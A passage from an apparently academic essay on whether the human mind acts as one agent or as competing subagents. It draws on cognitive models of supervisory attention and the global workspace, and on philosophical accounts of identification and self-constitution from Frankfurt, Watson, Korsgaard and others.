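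If each of the same three subagents could veto any change, the person would never switch options, because every switch would make one subagent worse off. If the subagents instead gave 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third, each option would get 3 points and the person would be indifferent. The person's choices therefore depend on how the subagents' preferences are combined as well as on what each subagent prefers. Sotala points out more generally that many ways of combining several agents' preferences do not give a consistent ordering.

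Regenwetter and colleagues' hypothetical chooser held these same three rankings, each a third of the time. If one subagent, picked at random each time, made the choice alone, the person would sometimes reverse a choice, as that chooser did. A majority vote would give the same answer every time. Repeated choices could therefore distinguish a person whose parts take turns from one whose parts vote, but not a vote from a single rule that produces cycles by itself, like the coffee drinker's.

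### When a part counts as an agent

Sotala makes a broad case for describing the mind in terms of subagents. He draws on a theory in which many brain systems send bids for different actions to the basal ganglia, and the winning bid suppresses the others. In his example, someone habitually looks at his phone when bored, although he thinks letting his mind wander would be more useful. Sotala treats the habit and the planning system as separate subagents, and akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, as a disagreement between them that the habit wins.

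One objection is that a habit has no goal. It makes a bored person reach for the phone without aiming at any result. Sotala describes the example as a drastic simplification. Minsky's Builder and Bisin and Iantchev's advisers are no better candidates for having goals, because they carry out fixed jobs or hold fixed recommendations. The food network in Dulberg and colleagues' simulations comes closer. If the food moved, the network would learn to favour a different route, so knowing that it gets its reward from food helps to predict moves it has not yet learned. Those moves would be much harder to predict from a wiring diagram.

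A reader commenting on *Why Subagents?* raises a related worry. A part of a person is an agent only to the extent that it makes sense to predict it as if it had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. But theorists divided the person into parts because that stance seemed to fail for the whole, and it may fail for the parts too.

Describing a habit as a subagent with opinions can also make the theory too flexible. According to Sotala, people keep a bad habit because some subsystems remain unconvinced that the alternative is better, so the system as a whole has not judged it better. That comes close to saying that people always do what their subagents collectively believe is best. He does make one testable prediction, that people quickly drop even entrenched habits when the alternative is clearly better and feedback is rapid. The cinema-goers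 who ate stale popcorn count against it, since they got feedback with every mouthful.

Sotala's case is stronger for what he calls protectors, an idea from Internal Family Systems therapy. A protector is a subagent that blocks any action resembling one that once ended badly. In Sotala's invented example, Eric learned as a child that refusing requests was unsafe. As an adult he agrees to too much, so he starts to avoid people who might ask him for things. When that fails, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. If each behaviour that is blocked or fails is replaced by another with the same result, it is natural to say that something in Eric is trying to bring that result about.

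However, ordinary learning could produce the same sequence if each new behaviour happened to bring relief and Eric then repeated it. A subagent with a goal could adopt a new behaviour as soon as Eric had reason to think it would work, whereas a reinforced response would grow stronger only after it had brought relief.

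## Supervisory attention and the global workspace

A brain with many controllers could still serve one set of goals if one process oversaw the rest, or if all the controllers worked from the same information. Norman and Shallice proposed such an overseeing process, a supervisory attentional system that steers the competition among routine actions. In the global workspace theories of Bernard Baars and of Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, selected information becomes available to specialist processes all over the brain.

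### How routine actions compete

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) sets out a theory that starts from the idea that well-practised actions can run without attention. Donald Norman wanted to explain slips of action, and the psychologist Alan Baddeley gives the example of a man who sets off for the supermarket on a Saturday morning and ends up at his office (*Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, 2021). Tim Shallice wanted to understand why some patients with frontal lobe damage behave so strangely.

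The theory's basic unit is the schema, a stored procedure for a well-learned action such as changing gear. Schemas form hierarchies, so selecting "drive to work" activates the schemas for steering, braking and turning. Each schema has an activation value and takes control when that value passes a threshold. Several things raise or lower the value:

- a higher schema of which it is a component
- triggers, which are conditions in the surroundings that match the schema, such as a familiar junction
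- rival schemas, which inhibit it if they need the same muscles or mental resources
- motivation, which works slowly and favours the person's long-term goals
- deliberate attention from the supervisory system

Norman and Shallice call the competition among schemas contention scheduling. It also lets compatible actions overlap. When a skilled typist types "very", the right index finger can move towards "y" while the left types "v", but "r" has to wait because it needs the same finger as "v".

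The supervisory system influences action only by adding activation to schemas or taking it away. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring inhibition between rival schemas, that a schema needs an activation of 0.6 to trigger its action. A man driving to the supermarket reaches the junction where he usually turns left for work. Years of commuting give "turn left for the office" an activation of 0.7, while "turn right for the supermarket" has 0.4. If the supervisory system adds 0.3 to the right turn and takes 0.3 from the left, the values swap and he goes shopping. If he starts thinking about a phone call, they return to 0.7 and 0.4, and he drives to work.

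According to Norman and Shallice, people need the supervisory system to plan, to deal with something that has gone wrong, to do anything new, dangerous or difficult, and to resist a habit or temptation. One of them, for example, had decided not to take another bite of a very rich cake, but ate it when his attention lapsed briefly.

These slips can have a motive. Norman and Shallice discuss a man who went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his gardening boots and jacket. They accept that he may also have wanted to avoid work. In their theory, the sight of the boots and the wish to avoid work add to the same activation value, so neither need have been enough alone. The theory therefore has no sharp line between a slip and an action that serves an unacknowledged goal, which makes single anecdotes poor evidence for either the unified or the patchwork account.

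Datta, Cusack and colleagues (2008), in *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity*, tested the role of attention by having 25 volunteers watch digits appear one at a time and press a button for every digit except 3. The volunteers wrongly pressed on 41% of the 3s. The researchers compared the ordinary trials just before these errors with those just before a correctly withheld press. The P300, a brain wave that peaks about a third of a second after a stimulus, was smaller before errors. Its average size relative to an earlier wave was 0.92 before an error and 1.28 before a success.

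The two sets of trials were otherwise alike, so the difference suggests that attention had already declined before the slip. That fits a supervisory system whose influence fades. However, the volunteers were told to be both fast and accurate, so some errors may reflect a compromise between two aims instead of a lapse in pursuing one.

### A simulated cup of coffee

Norman and Shallice stated their theory only in words, so it was unclear whether competing schemas would produce orderly behaviour. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned the routine part of the theory into a computer program that simulates making instant coffee. The simulated breakfast tray holds 13 objects, including a sugar bowl, a milk carton, a salt packet and a bowl of cereal.

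The program has 22 schemas, and each achieves a goal. Two schemas with the same goal, such as adding sugar from the bowl and adding it from a packet, compete. When a schema finishes, the program marks its goal as achieved, and the schema loses activation so that the next can take over. In a typical run, the program took twelve actions to tear open the coffee packet and pour it into the mug, spoon in sugar, open the carton and pour in milk.

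Cooper and Shallice then simulated brain damage by changing one setting, which controls how much of a schema's outside input comes from higher schemas and how much from the objects in view. They ran the task 50 times at each value from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01.

| Share of input from higher schemas | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.95 | Made coffee without errors |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | Usually left out one part of the task because it reused the wrong object, such as the sugar packet in place of the milk carton |
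| 0.60 to 0.65 | Left out more single steps and repeated actions |
| Below 0.35 | Mostly picked up and put down the same object again and again |

The behaviour in the last row resembles that of the patients who use whatever is within reach. Cooper and Shallice compared the program's behaviour in the middle range with that of HH, a man with damage to the inner surface of his frontal lobes. Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues had filmed him at 28 hospital breakfasts. Both HH and the program varied greatly from one attempt to the next and performed many actions that did not advance the task.

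The program did not match HH's most striking errors. He put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times, and also butter, salt and orange juice. The program almost never used such wrong ingredients when only the one setting changed. Cooper and Shallice suggest that HH was in the middle of eating breakfast, so the oatmeal was already on his mind, or that he had a second impairment that weakened the link between schemas and objects. Either could be true, but a model is harder to refute if it allows an extra impairment whenever a patient does not fit.

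Shallice had attributed slips to a weakened supervisory system. Schwartz's group objected that slips happen in routine tasks, which the supervisory system is not supposed to control, and blamed weak top-down control within the routine system. Cooper and Shallice's simulation had no model of the supervisory system, but its behaviour still became disorganised in recognisable ways. Its only overall goal was to make coffee, yet it could spend a whole trial toying with a spoon. Purposeless or contrary actions are therefore compatible with the unified account if the goal has too little influence on the schemas.

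### Who supervises the supervisor

The supervisory system explains how a driver can override his usual route to work and go to the supermarket, but something must make the system favour the supermarket. If the system is a single agent with one set of goals, the theory assumes the unity it was supposed to explain. If it has parts, they might conflict and would seem to need a supervisor of their own. This is the regress objection. Philosophers call the assumed inner agent a homunculus, a little man in the head.

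Baddeley adopted the supervisory system as the "central executive" of his theory of working memory, and he accepts that it could be just another homunculus. He thinks a homunculus is a useful reminder of an unsolved problem, as long as nobody mistakes it for a solution. He proposed to list the jobs it does and explain them one by one until the homunculus was no longer needed. He listed four: focusing attention, dividing attention between tasks, switching between tasks, and working with long-term memory.

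Studies of divided attention gave the clearest results. Baddeley's group asked people to track a moving target while repeating sequences of digits. They first adjusted the difficulty of each task so that everyone did about equally well on it alone. Healthy people, young or old, did nearly as well when they combined the tasks, but patients with Alzheimer's disease did much worse. Task switching was less promising, since there seem to be several ways to switch tasks and no single ability behind them.

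Shallice also divided the supervisory system. Shallice and Burgess (1996), in *The domain of supervisory processes and temporal organization of behaviour*, based their argument on patients with frontal damage, who as a group do badly on several tests of control. If the patients had lost one general ability, those who did badly on one measure should also have done badly on the others, but some of the correlations were very low. Shallice (2006), in *Contrasting domains in the control of action*, placed schema selection further to the left in the prefrontal cortex than error checking.

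Cooper (2010), in *Cognitive Control*, reviews a study by Akira Miyake and colleagues in which 137 healthy people did nine simple tests. The scores best fitted a model with three abilities: inhibiting a response, shifting between tasks and updating memory. These abilities were moderately correlated, so they were distinct but not wholly independent. The correlation might come from a common executive process. It might also arise because, as *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* points out, even simple tests draw on several processes at once.

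Cooper notes that dividing control into functions partly removes the need for a homunculus but leaves open how the control processes are themselves controlled. Models of the Stroop task partly solve this problem. In this task, people see a colour word such as RED printed in blue ink and must name the ink colour. They are slow because reading is so practised that it interferes. In the standard model, units that represent the instruction "name the colour" strengthen the weaker colour-naming pathway. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues added a process that measures how strongly the possible responses conflict and increases this support when conflict is high.

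That loop works like a thermostat, measuring one quantity and adjusting another, and nothing in it resembles a little man. But it settles only how hard to pursue a task. The task itself is set from outside the model, just as the experimenter sets it for the volunteer. Norman and Shallice similarly accept that an act of will also depends on a "mandated decision", the knowledge that one is to reach a particular end. Simple processes can therefore end the regress for the mechanics of control, but not for the question of whether the brain has one set of goals, because a supervisory system of this kind could enforce a diet in the morning and a craving in the evening equally well.

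### The global workspace

In workspace theories, no process acts as supervisor. Baars proposed in the 1980s that the mind consists mostly of specialised processes that work quickly, unconsciously and in parallel on narrow tasks such as recognising faces, parsing sentences or guiding the hand. These processes compete to get their information into a shared workspace that holds very little at a time, and whatever gets in is broadcast to all the others. Baars identified this broadcast with consciousness. A driver may steer round a pothole unconsciously, but once he is conscious of a burning smell, he can name it, remember it, worry about it and pull over.

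In the late 1990s, Dehaene and Changeux proposed that the workspace depends on neurons with long fibres that connect distant areas, especially the prefrontal and parietal cortex. A stimulus first activates specialist areas, such as those for vision. If the signal is strong enough and the person attends to it, the long-range neurons respond and send activity back to the specialist areas, which strengthens the signal. Past a threshold, this loop sustains itself and activity suddenly spreads across the cortex, which Dehaene and Changeux call ignition. A signal that stays below the threshold fades, though it may still have some unconscious influence.

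Dehaene's group tested the idea by flashing a digit and then, after a variable delay, covering it with shapes that made it hard to see. Early activity in visual areas grew steadily with the delay. Later activity, which began more than a quarter of a second after the digit and reached frontal and parietal areas, rose steeply at about the delay where people began to report seeing the digit. A threshold would produce a sudden change like this. But people who see a digit also prepare to report it, so the late activity could reflect that preparation as well as the seeing.

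### Testing the workspace against a rival

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories with no stake in either theory, tested the workspace theory against Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. On Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its supporters expect to find the basis of conscious experience mainly at the back of the cortex, whereas workspace theorists consider the prefrontal cortex essential. Supporters of both theories helped design the test and agreed beforehand on which results would count against their theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

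Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button when one of a few target pictures appeared. The researchers recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in one group, sensors outside the head in another, and electrodes inside the skull in a third.

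Varying how long the picture was shown distinguished the theories' predictions. If experience depends on activity at the back of the cortex, that activity should last as long as the picture does, with areas there staying synchronised throughout. If a workspace is responsible, the prefrontal cortex should ignite when the picture appears and again when it disappears, because both events change what the person sees.

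The results supported some predictions of each theory. Activity in visual areas tracked how long the picture lasted, and frontal areas carried information about what kind of picture it was and briefly synchronised with visual areas. But the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory requires. They also generally did not find ignition when the picture disappeared, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features that people could plainly see.

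The consortium did not declare a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. They could reply that nothing in the task depended on when a picture vanished, so people may have paid no attention to it. That is plausible, but they had agreed to the prediction in advance. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that poor recordings are unlikely to explain the missing prefrontal response, because the disappearance produced clear responses elsewhere in the brain and the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared. Supporters of integrated information theory have a better case for blaming the recordings. Surgeons place electrodes where a patient's epilepsy requires them, so the electrodes cover only parts of the cortex and would miss synchrony between other areas.

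Unlike Dehaene's digit experiment, the test also could not compare seen stimuli with unseen ones, because every picture was easy to see. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from and intervene in the brain much more directly than in humans.

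The missing second ignition matters less for whether a brain has one set of goals than it does for theories of consciousness. Information about the pictures did reach frontal areas, so global workspace theory could be roughly right that the brain circulates selected information widely, even if it is wrong as an account of experience.

### Sharing information and sharing goals

Suppose a woman on a diet sees a cake, and the sight of it enters the workspace. One process that prepares reaching, another that recalls past cakes, a third that plans the week's meals and a fourth that produces speech can now all use the information. Because the workspace holds so little, these processes are unlikely to be responding to different objects at the same moment, which helps them work together. But the broadcast doesn't specify what to do about the cake, so the reaching and planning processes can receive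 the same information and support opposite actions.

The workspace might broadcast goals too. If the thought "I am on a diet" reached every process, each could adjust its work to suit. The Stroop task, in which volunteers name the ink color of a printed color word, is a good test of this idea. They know the instruction, can repeat it, and have no wish to read the word aloud, yet the word still slows them down. Patients with frontal lobe damage have a more severe form of this problem when they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. They keep using the old rule even when the examiner tells them it is wrong.

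Interference in the Stroop task reflects a limit on control rather than a conflict of goals, because the reading process has no goal of its own. The task still shows that a goal can be conscious and reportable without governing every process that affects behaviour. Broadcasting a goal through the global workspace can unite the brain's goals only if the receiving processes respond to it, and workspace theories do not imply that they will.

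Shared goals may not require shared information either. A few callosal fibres can be enough to integrate the hemispheres, but L.B.'s hemispheres judged people much alike without any.

The workspace's limited capacity is a better argument for the unified account. If only one thing can occupy the workspace at a time, conscious planning, at least, proceeds one goal at a time, and a person can compare the cake with the diet by bringing each to mind in turn. She could then use the workspace to settle conflicts among the goals that reach it. This would not extend to processes that run without the workspace, and it doesn't explain which process decides whether the cake or the diet comes to mind next.

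### Newer circuits on top of older ones

Many of the processes that run without the workspace are much older than the cortex that supports it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), an opinion paper that contrasts brains with AI agents, summarises a common view that as nervous systems evolved, newer circuits seldom replaced older controllers and instead "modulate, bias, and coordinate them". Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem still manage posture, breathing and walking. Loops through the basal ganglia help choose among competing actions, and the cortex supplies predictions and context that influence the layers below.

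Norman and Shallice's supervisory system likewise can bias routine schemas but cannot do their work. The arrangement also shows that the parts of a unified agent need little information. When the man does get to the supermarket, the neurons in his spinal cord coordinate his legs without any information about where he is going or why. They serve his goal because higher circuits have set them to produce walking, which is all he needs from them.

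An older controller that keeps its own way of responding can also resist control by the layers above it. When a swimmer decides to hold her breath, cortical control suppresses the brainstem's breathing rhythm for a while. But as carbon dioxide builds up in her blood, the drive to breathe grows until she can no longer suppress it, and she inhales even if her head is still under water. This response normally keeps her alive, much as approaching a sign of grain helped the pigeon's ancestors.

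## Philosophical accounts of identification and self-constitution

The swimmer's decision to hold her breath and her urge to breathe both come from her brain, but most people would say the decision was hers and the urge overcame her. Several philosophers have tried to explain this difference. If they succeed, a person with many controllers could still be one agent, because only some of what her brain does would count as her own action.

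### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt (1971, reprinted in Watson 1982) proposed that the difference depends on what people want their own desires to be. He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's desires a second-order desire. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but want never to take it. Someone has a second-order *volition* when she wants a particular desire to move her to act.

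Frankfurt imagines three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The craving is his, but because he sides against it, he can say that it moves him against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but does not care which one moves him, though he may plan cleverly to get the drug. Frankfurt thinks all animals and very young children are wantons. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, although the craving would have moved him in any case.

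Frankfurt calls siding with a desire "identification". His addicts differ in whether they identify with their craving, but a record of their drug-taking would not show this. An economist who fitted a utility function to their choices would conclude that they all prefer the drug to abstinence. Offering them a pill that removed the craving might show the difference, since the unwilling addict would want it and the willing addict would refuse it.

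### Watson's objection

Suppose the unwilling addict grows tired of the struggle. He still wants his desire to abstain to win, but he now also wants his craving to win so that he can have some peace. These second-order desires conflict. Frankfurt's theory seems to need a third-order desire to settle which of them is really his, but his third-order desires could conflict too.

Watson argued in 1975 that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring which of them wins.

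Frankfurt anticipated the regress of higher-order desires. He wrote in 1971 that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work need not ask whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that if the commitment just means refusing to ask further questions, it is arbitrary. If it means more than that, then commitment, not the hierarchy of desires, explains what makes a desire someone's own. He also thought Frankfurt had misdescribed deliberation, because people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking and seldom ask which of their desires should move them.

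Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A woman may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees anything good in the act, so the desire gives them no reason to do it, not even a weak one. A person's values, for Watson, are the principles and ends that she would state, in a calm and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that her values determine what she does.

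Watson's appeal to values stops the regress without a highest order of desire. A person can reject some of her values, but only by relying on others, so she can never reject them all at once. Watson also saw that guilt is a poor guide to values. Someone may feel that divorce is wicked because of his upbringing, though on reflection he sees no reason to stay married.

Watson's account has trouble with people who cheerfully do what they think is not best. A guest who stays late at a party when he thinks he ought to go home does not feel that staying is something that happened to him. Watson later conceded that people can freely do what they do not value most.

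### Wholeheartedness

Frankfurt changed his answer over the following decades. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe a stage at which he explained identification by decisions, using the example of someone who checks a sum repeatedly. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but stopping is reasonable if the person is confident that further checks would give the same result, even though he could continue. Likewise, a person who settles on a desire with this kind of confidence does not end the series of higher-order desires arbitrarily.

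In his later lectures, published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) treated identification as the default. People ordinarily accept their desires without noticing, sometimes with approval and sometimes in "weary resignation", and externalise the desires they cannot accept. His example is a father who loves his son and suddenly wants to kill him. The desire is real, but it gives the father no reason at all to fire his pistol, because he does not accept his son's death as one of his goals. A person is wholehearted when no desire at any level opposes the one that moves him.

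Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction is a better answer to Watson, because it explains ownership by the absence of opposition and so needs no further desire. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, still questions whether Frankfurt solved the regress. One difficulty is that opposition can be missing for bad reasons, as in someone too depressed to want any change. Another is indoctrination. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lives, might have exactly the second-order volitions Frankfurt requires. Frankfurt accepts that a person's history does not matter. In his view, people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, however they acquired them.

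Frankfurt's comparison of unwelcome desires to spasms fits the man whose hand would not let go of the table tennis ball better than it fits the unwilling addict. The man did not intend to grip the ball, whereas the addict intends to take the drug and may go to great trouble to get it. So someone can disown an action he carefully planned, and testing whether he intended it would not show whether it was his in Frankfurt's sense.

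### What the agent adds

According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, an action is behaviour that a person's mental states cause in the right way. A desire and a belief produce an intention, and the intention produces a movement. In 1992 David Velleman objected that the person does nothing in this account and is only the place where it happens. Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* quotes his statement of the problem, "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

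His example is a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. He finds himself replying more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over several weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his remarks. His desires caused an intention, which caused his words, as the standard theory requires. Yet it seems to him that his resentment, rather than he himself, was speaking.

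Velleman answered that something in the mind must play the agent's part, and that the best candidate is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire adds its strength to whichever motive seems to have the best reasons behind it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man's wish to quarrel has a strength of 5 and his wish to keep his friend has a strength of 3. Without the desire to act on reasons, he quarrels. If that desire has a strength of 4 and he judges that he has better reason to keep his friend, the wish to keep his friend rises to 7 and he doesn't quarrel. Velleman would say that the man has thrown his weight behind that wish. Norman and Shallice's supervisory system influences routine actions in much the same way.

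Velleman singles out the desire to act on reasons because of what it does. The obvious objection is Watson's, that this is one more desire, but it differs from resentment in that a person cannot disown it by reflecting. He can stand back from his resentment and ask whether he has reason to act on it. If he asks whether he has reason to act on his desire to act on reasons, that same desire is already moving him.

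Velleman later developed the idea into a claim about action in general. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he argues that action has a constitutive aim, which defines success in action as such, much as truth defines success in belief (Velleman, 2014). He came to describe this aim as doing what makes sense to oneself.

Hornsby thinks Velleman should not have looked for the agent inside the mind, and that philosophers should reject the standard theory and start from a person's place in the world. If she is right, a brain scan that found nothing like the desire Velleman describes would not show that there are no agents. His proposal is easier to refute, and so more useful here, because it identifies a process that could be missing.

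### Korsgaard's argument

For Velleman, the agent's part belongs to a particular motive. Christine Korsgaard argued in 2009 that no part of a person is the agent, and that people make themselves into agents by acting. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-conscious creature notices its own impulses. When it is afraid, it is aware of wanting to run, so it can ask whether to run.
2. Once it has asked, the impulse no longer settles what it will do.
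3. The creature has only one body and cannot avoid doing something, since staying put is also a choice. It must therefore settle the conflict among its impulses.
4. If the strongest impulse simply took over, the movement would come from something in the creature and not from the creature as a whole.
5. To act as a whole, it must choose on some ground other than the strength of its impulses. That ground is a principle, such as running from dangers it cannot fight.
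6. The principle must cover more than the present case. If the creature adopted a new principle to suit each impulse, following its principles would be no different from obeying whichever impulse came along.
7. By following such a principle, the creature makes itself one agent and the author of what it does.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fifth. A creature with one body needs some way of settling conflicts, but it need not be a principle. Competition among bids in the basal ganglia would be enough to keep an animal from running left and right at once. Korsgaard's reply, in the fourth step, is that the result would not be the creature's own action. The argument therefore depends on a view of what counts as an action and cannot show that a brain must contain anything more than competition.

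Korsgaard contrasts two models of the soul. In the first, the combat model, reason and passion are forces that fight, and the person acts on whichever wins. She asks who the person is in this picture. If the person is neither force, they only watch the fight, and if the person is reason, it is unclear why what they do when passion wins is ever their own action.

The constitutional model comes from Plato, who compared the soul to a city. A city goes to war when its assembly votes for war under its constitution, even if many citizens vote against it, but not when one citizen raids a neighbouring city on his own. In the soul, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to accept it, and spirit carries out the decision. When Plato's thirsty man refuses to drink, his appetite has proposed drinking and his reason has rejected the proposal. The refusal is his because he reached it by the procedure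 that makes him one person, and he remains one person even though he is thirsty.

Most of the mathematical models of conflict in the brain are combat models. The pigeon model, for example, only weighs the push to peck against the learned preference for withholding. A constitution would also require an impulse to lose its influence once the person has rejected it. Interference in the Stroop task suggests that people often fall short of this. Korsgaard can allow for such failures because she thinks people constitute themselves better or worse.

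Her example of doing it badly is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees a book in a shop window and goes in, then meets a friend and follows him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache before his beer arrives. He goes home in too much pain to study. Each impulse made sense when it came, but he finished none of the things he started. The patchwork account would describe him as a series of policies that control his behaviour in turn.

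### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and Velleman both hoped to derive standards for action from what it is to be an agent. David Enoch objected in 2006 that this cannot work. Even if acting requires unity, or the aim of making sense to oneself, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", who does things very much like acting but without the required unity or aim. He would be like a person who hears that chess players must try to give checkmate and replies that he does not care whether he is playing chess. Enoch argued that showing he ought to care would require a reason to be an agent, which what it is to be an agent cannot supply.

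Defenders such as Luca Ferrero answered that agency differs from chess because no one can leave it. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth playing. But someone who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is already deliberating about reasons, which is what agents do, so he cannot ask the question from outside agency.

Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. A man stuck in a chess game he could never quit could still move the pieces without caring who won. This seems right as an objection to deriving morality from agency. Ferrero's point shows that anyone who asks for reasons is acting as an agent while he asks, but it doesn't cover the times when the same person drives to the office out of habit or eats stale popcorn.

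### Acting well without reflection

All these accounts privilege the part of a person that reflects or judges, though Frankfurt's later version requires little reflection. Nomy Arpaly argues that people can act better than they judge. Her best-known case is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who travels with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn him in. When two men looking for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, Huck cannot go through with it. He says Jim is white, then despises himself for his weakness.

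On Watson's 1975 account, Huck Finn was not free when he protected Jim, since his motives overcame his judgement. Korsgaard's model would treat his act as a failure to govern himself. Arpaly thinks he deserves moral praise because weeks on the raft had made him see Jim as a person like himself, and he responded to that, though he could not have stated it as a reason. If he had acted only from passing squeamishness, his act would have been lucky rather than good. Huck's own explanation is wrong, so the reader has to judge his motive from how he behaves over many chapters.

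In a 2000 essay, Arpaly extended the point to rational choice. A student named Emily believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and miserable and eventually leaves, thinking herself irrational. Her feelings may have responded to good evidence that the work did not suit her, which her deliberate judgement overlooked. If so, leaving was more rational than staying.

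Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed a different test of ownership in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*. On Arpaly's (1999) account, an action expresses a person to the extent that its motives are deep and fit with her other deep beliefs and desires. The motives can come from reason or appetite. This test suits a divided brain better than Watson's because it privileges no controller and lets ownership come in degrees. It is harder to apply, though, because it requires establishing which of a person's motives are deep.

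In a 2015 book, John Doris attacks what he calls reflectivism, the view that people exercise agency when accurate reflection on themselves guides what they do. His argument rests on experiments in which people act on causes they would not accept as reasons. In one experiment, researchers hung a picture above the box where university staff paid for coffee. People paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed a pair of eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers. Doris argues that because such causes could influence almost any action, people can seldom be confident that they acted for the reasons they give.

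The coffee experiment is weak evidence, since two later meta-analyses found that pictures of eyes do not generally make people more generous. But the argument does not depend on it, because the people who gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had rejected pose the same problem.

Doris thinks people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, even if they misunderstand themselves. They work out what they value largely by talking to one another. For example, a man who wrongly tells his friends that he gave up drinking for his children may then feel bound to act like a father who did, so his false explanation can help bring his behaviour into line with it.

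### Looking for the self among the controllers

If one of these accounts is right, neuroscientists might find a controller that does what the self is supposed to do. Julia Haas has come closest to connecting the philosophy with the neuroscience, in her work on akrasia, or weakness of will. Her contribution to The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* describes hardwired, habitual and deliberative systems that can each control a choice, corresponding to Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed control in the animal experiments. Each system estimates the likely accuracy of its own prediction, and the one with the highest estimate takes control, even if another predicts a better result.

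Weakness of will then stops being paradoxical. Haas assumes that judgements come from the deliberative system, so a person acts against her judgement whenever another system takes control. Donald Davidson describes a man in bed who remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. The man judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but gets up and brushes them anyway. Haas explains that brushing has worked out very well in the past, so the habitual system takes control.

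The toothbrushing example is less like a habit than it looks, because the man was already in bed and got up after remembering that he hadn't brushed his teeth. A stored response would more naturally have started at the sink. Haas adds in *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* that the habitual system keeps learning, so the man might get up once or twice and then stop. This prediction is testable, and it seems to fit toothbrushing better than a lifelong struggle to resist dessert.

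Haas has another explanation for J. L. Austin's example, in which he calmly helps himself to two portions of an ice-cream bombe when there is one for each diner. She suggests that his hardwired system reacted to the ice cream and removed the alternatives from his deliberation, so he planned smoothly with only one option left. She cites an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues in which people stopped considering a series of moves if it began with a large loss. This supports the idea that people drop options because of losses, but her explanation requires that an attractive reward can make them drop the alternatives. A referee also objected that someone who no longer considers the alternative may not be acting against his judgement. Haas answers that he may remain aware of options that his decision systems have dropped.

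Others think the judgement itself changes. In the same roundtable, Nora Heinzelmann describes a diner who resolves to skip dessert to sleep well. Both rewards gain value as they get closer, but dessert is much closer by the time the waiter arrives, so she now prefers it. This model predicts many reversals well, but Heinzelmann points out that it cannot easily describe someone who orders dessert while sincerely telling her friends that she would be better off without it.

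None of Haas's systems corresponds to the self in the philosophical accounts. The deliberative system seems the closest, but deliberation is not enough, since Frankfurt's wanton addict also deliberates. Watson contrasts Hume, for whom reason only calculates how to satisfy desires it has no part in choosing, with Plato, for whom reason also judges what is worth having. The deliberative system is reason in Hume's sense, because it searches through consequences for the highest reward and takes the rewards as given.

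The rule that allots control is no better a candidate for the agent. It resembles a constitution in Korsgaard's sense because it settles which part decides. But it assigns control by expected accuracy, and a rat could have the same rule without endorsing it. Haas does not claim that any one system is the agent. She notes that the habitual system is the person's own, so people have no reason to feel compelled when it takes control. Her view is closer to Arpaly's than to Watson's.

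Chandra Sripada disagrees, arguing in the roundtable that people have a distinct faculty of will and that only this faculty can explain the phenomenon. Zina Ward warns that any explanation that divides the mind "is only as solid as the partitions it relies on". The go/no-go experiments lend her warning some support, since part of what looked like a separate Pavlovian controller turned out to be a bias in instrumental learning.

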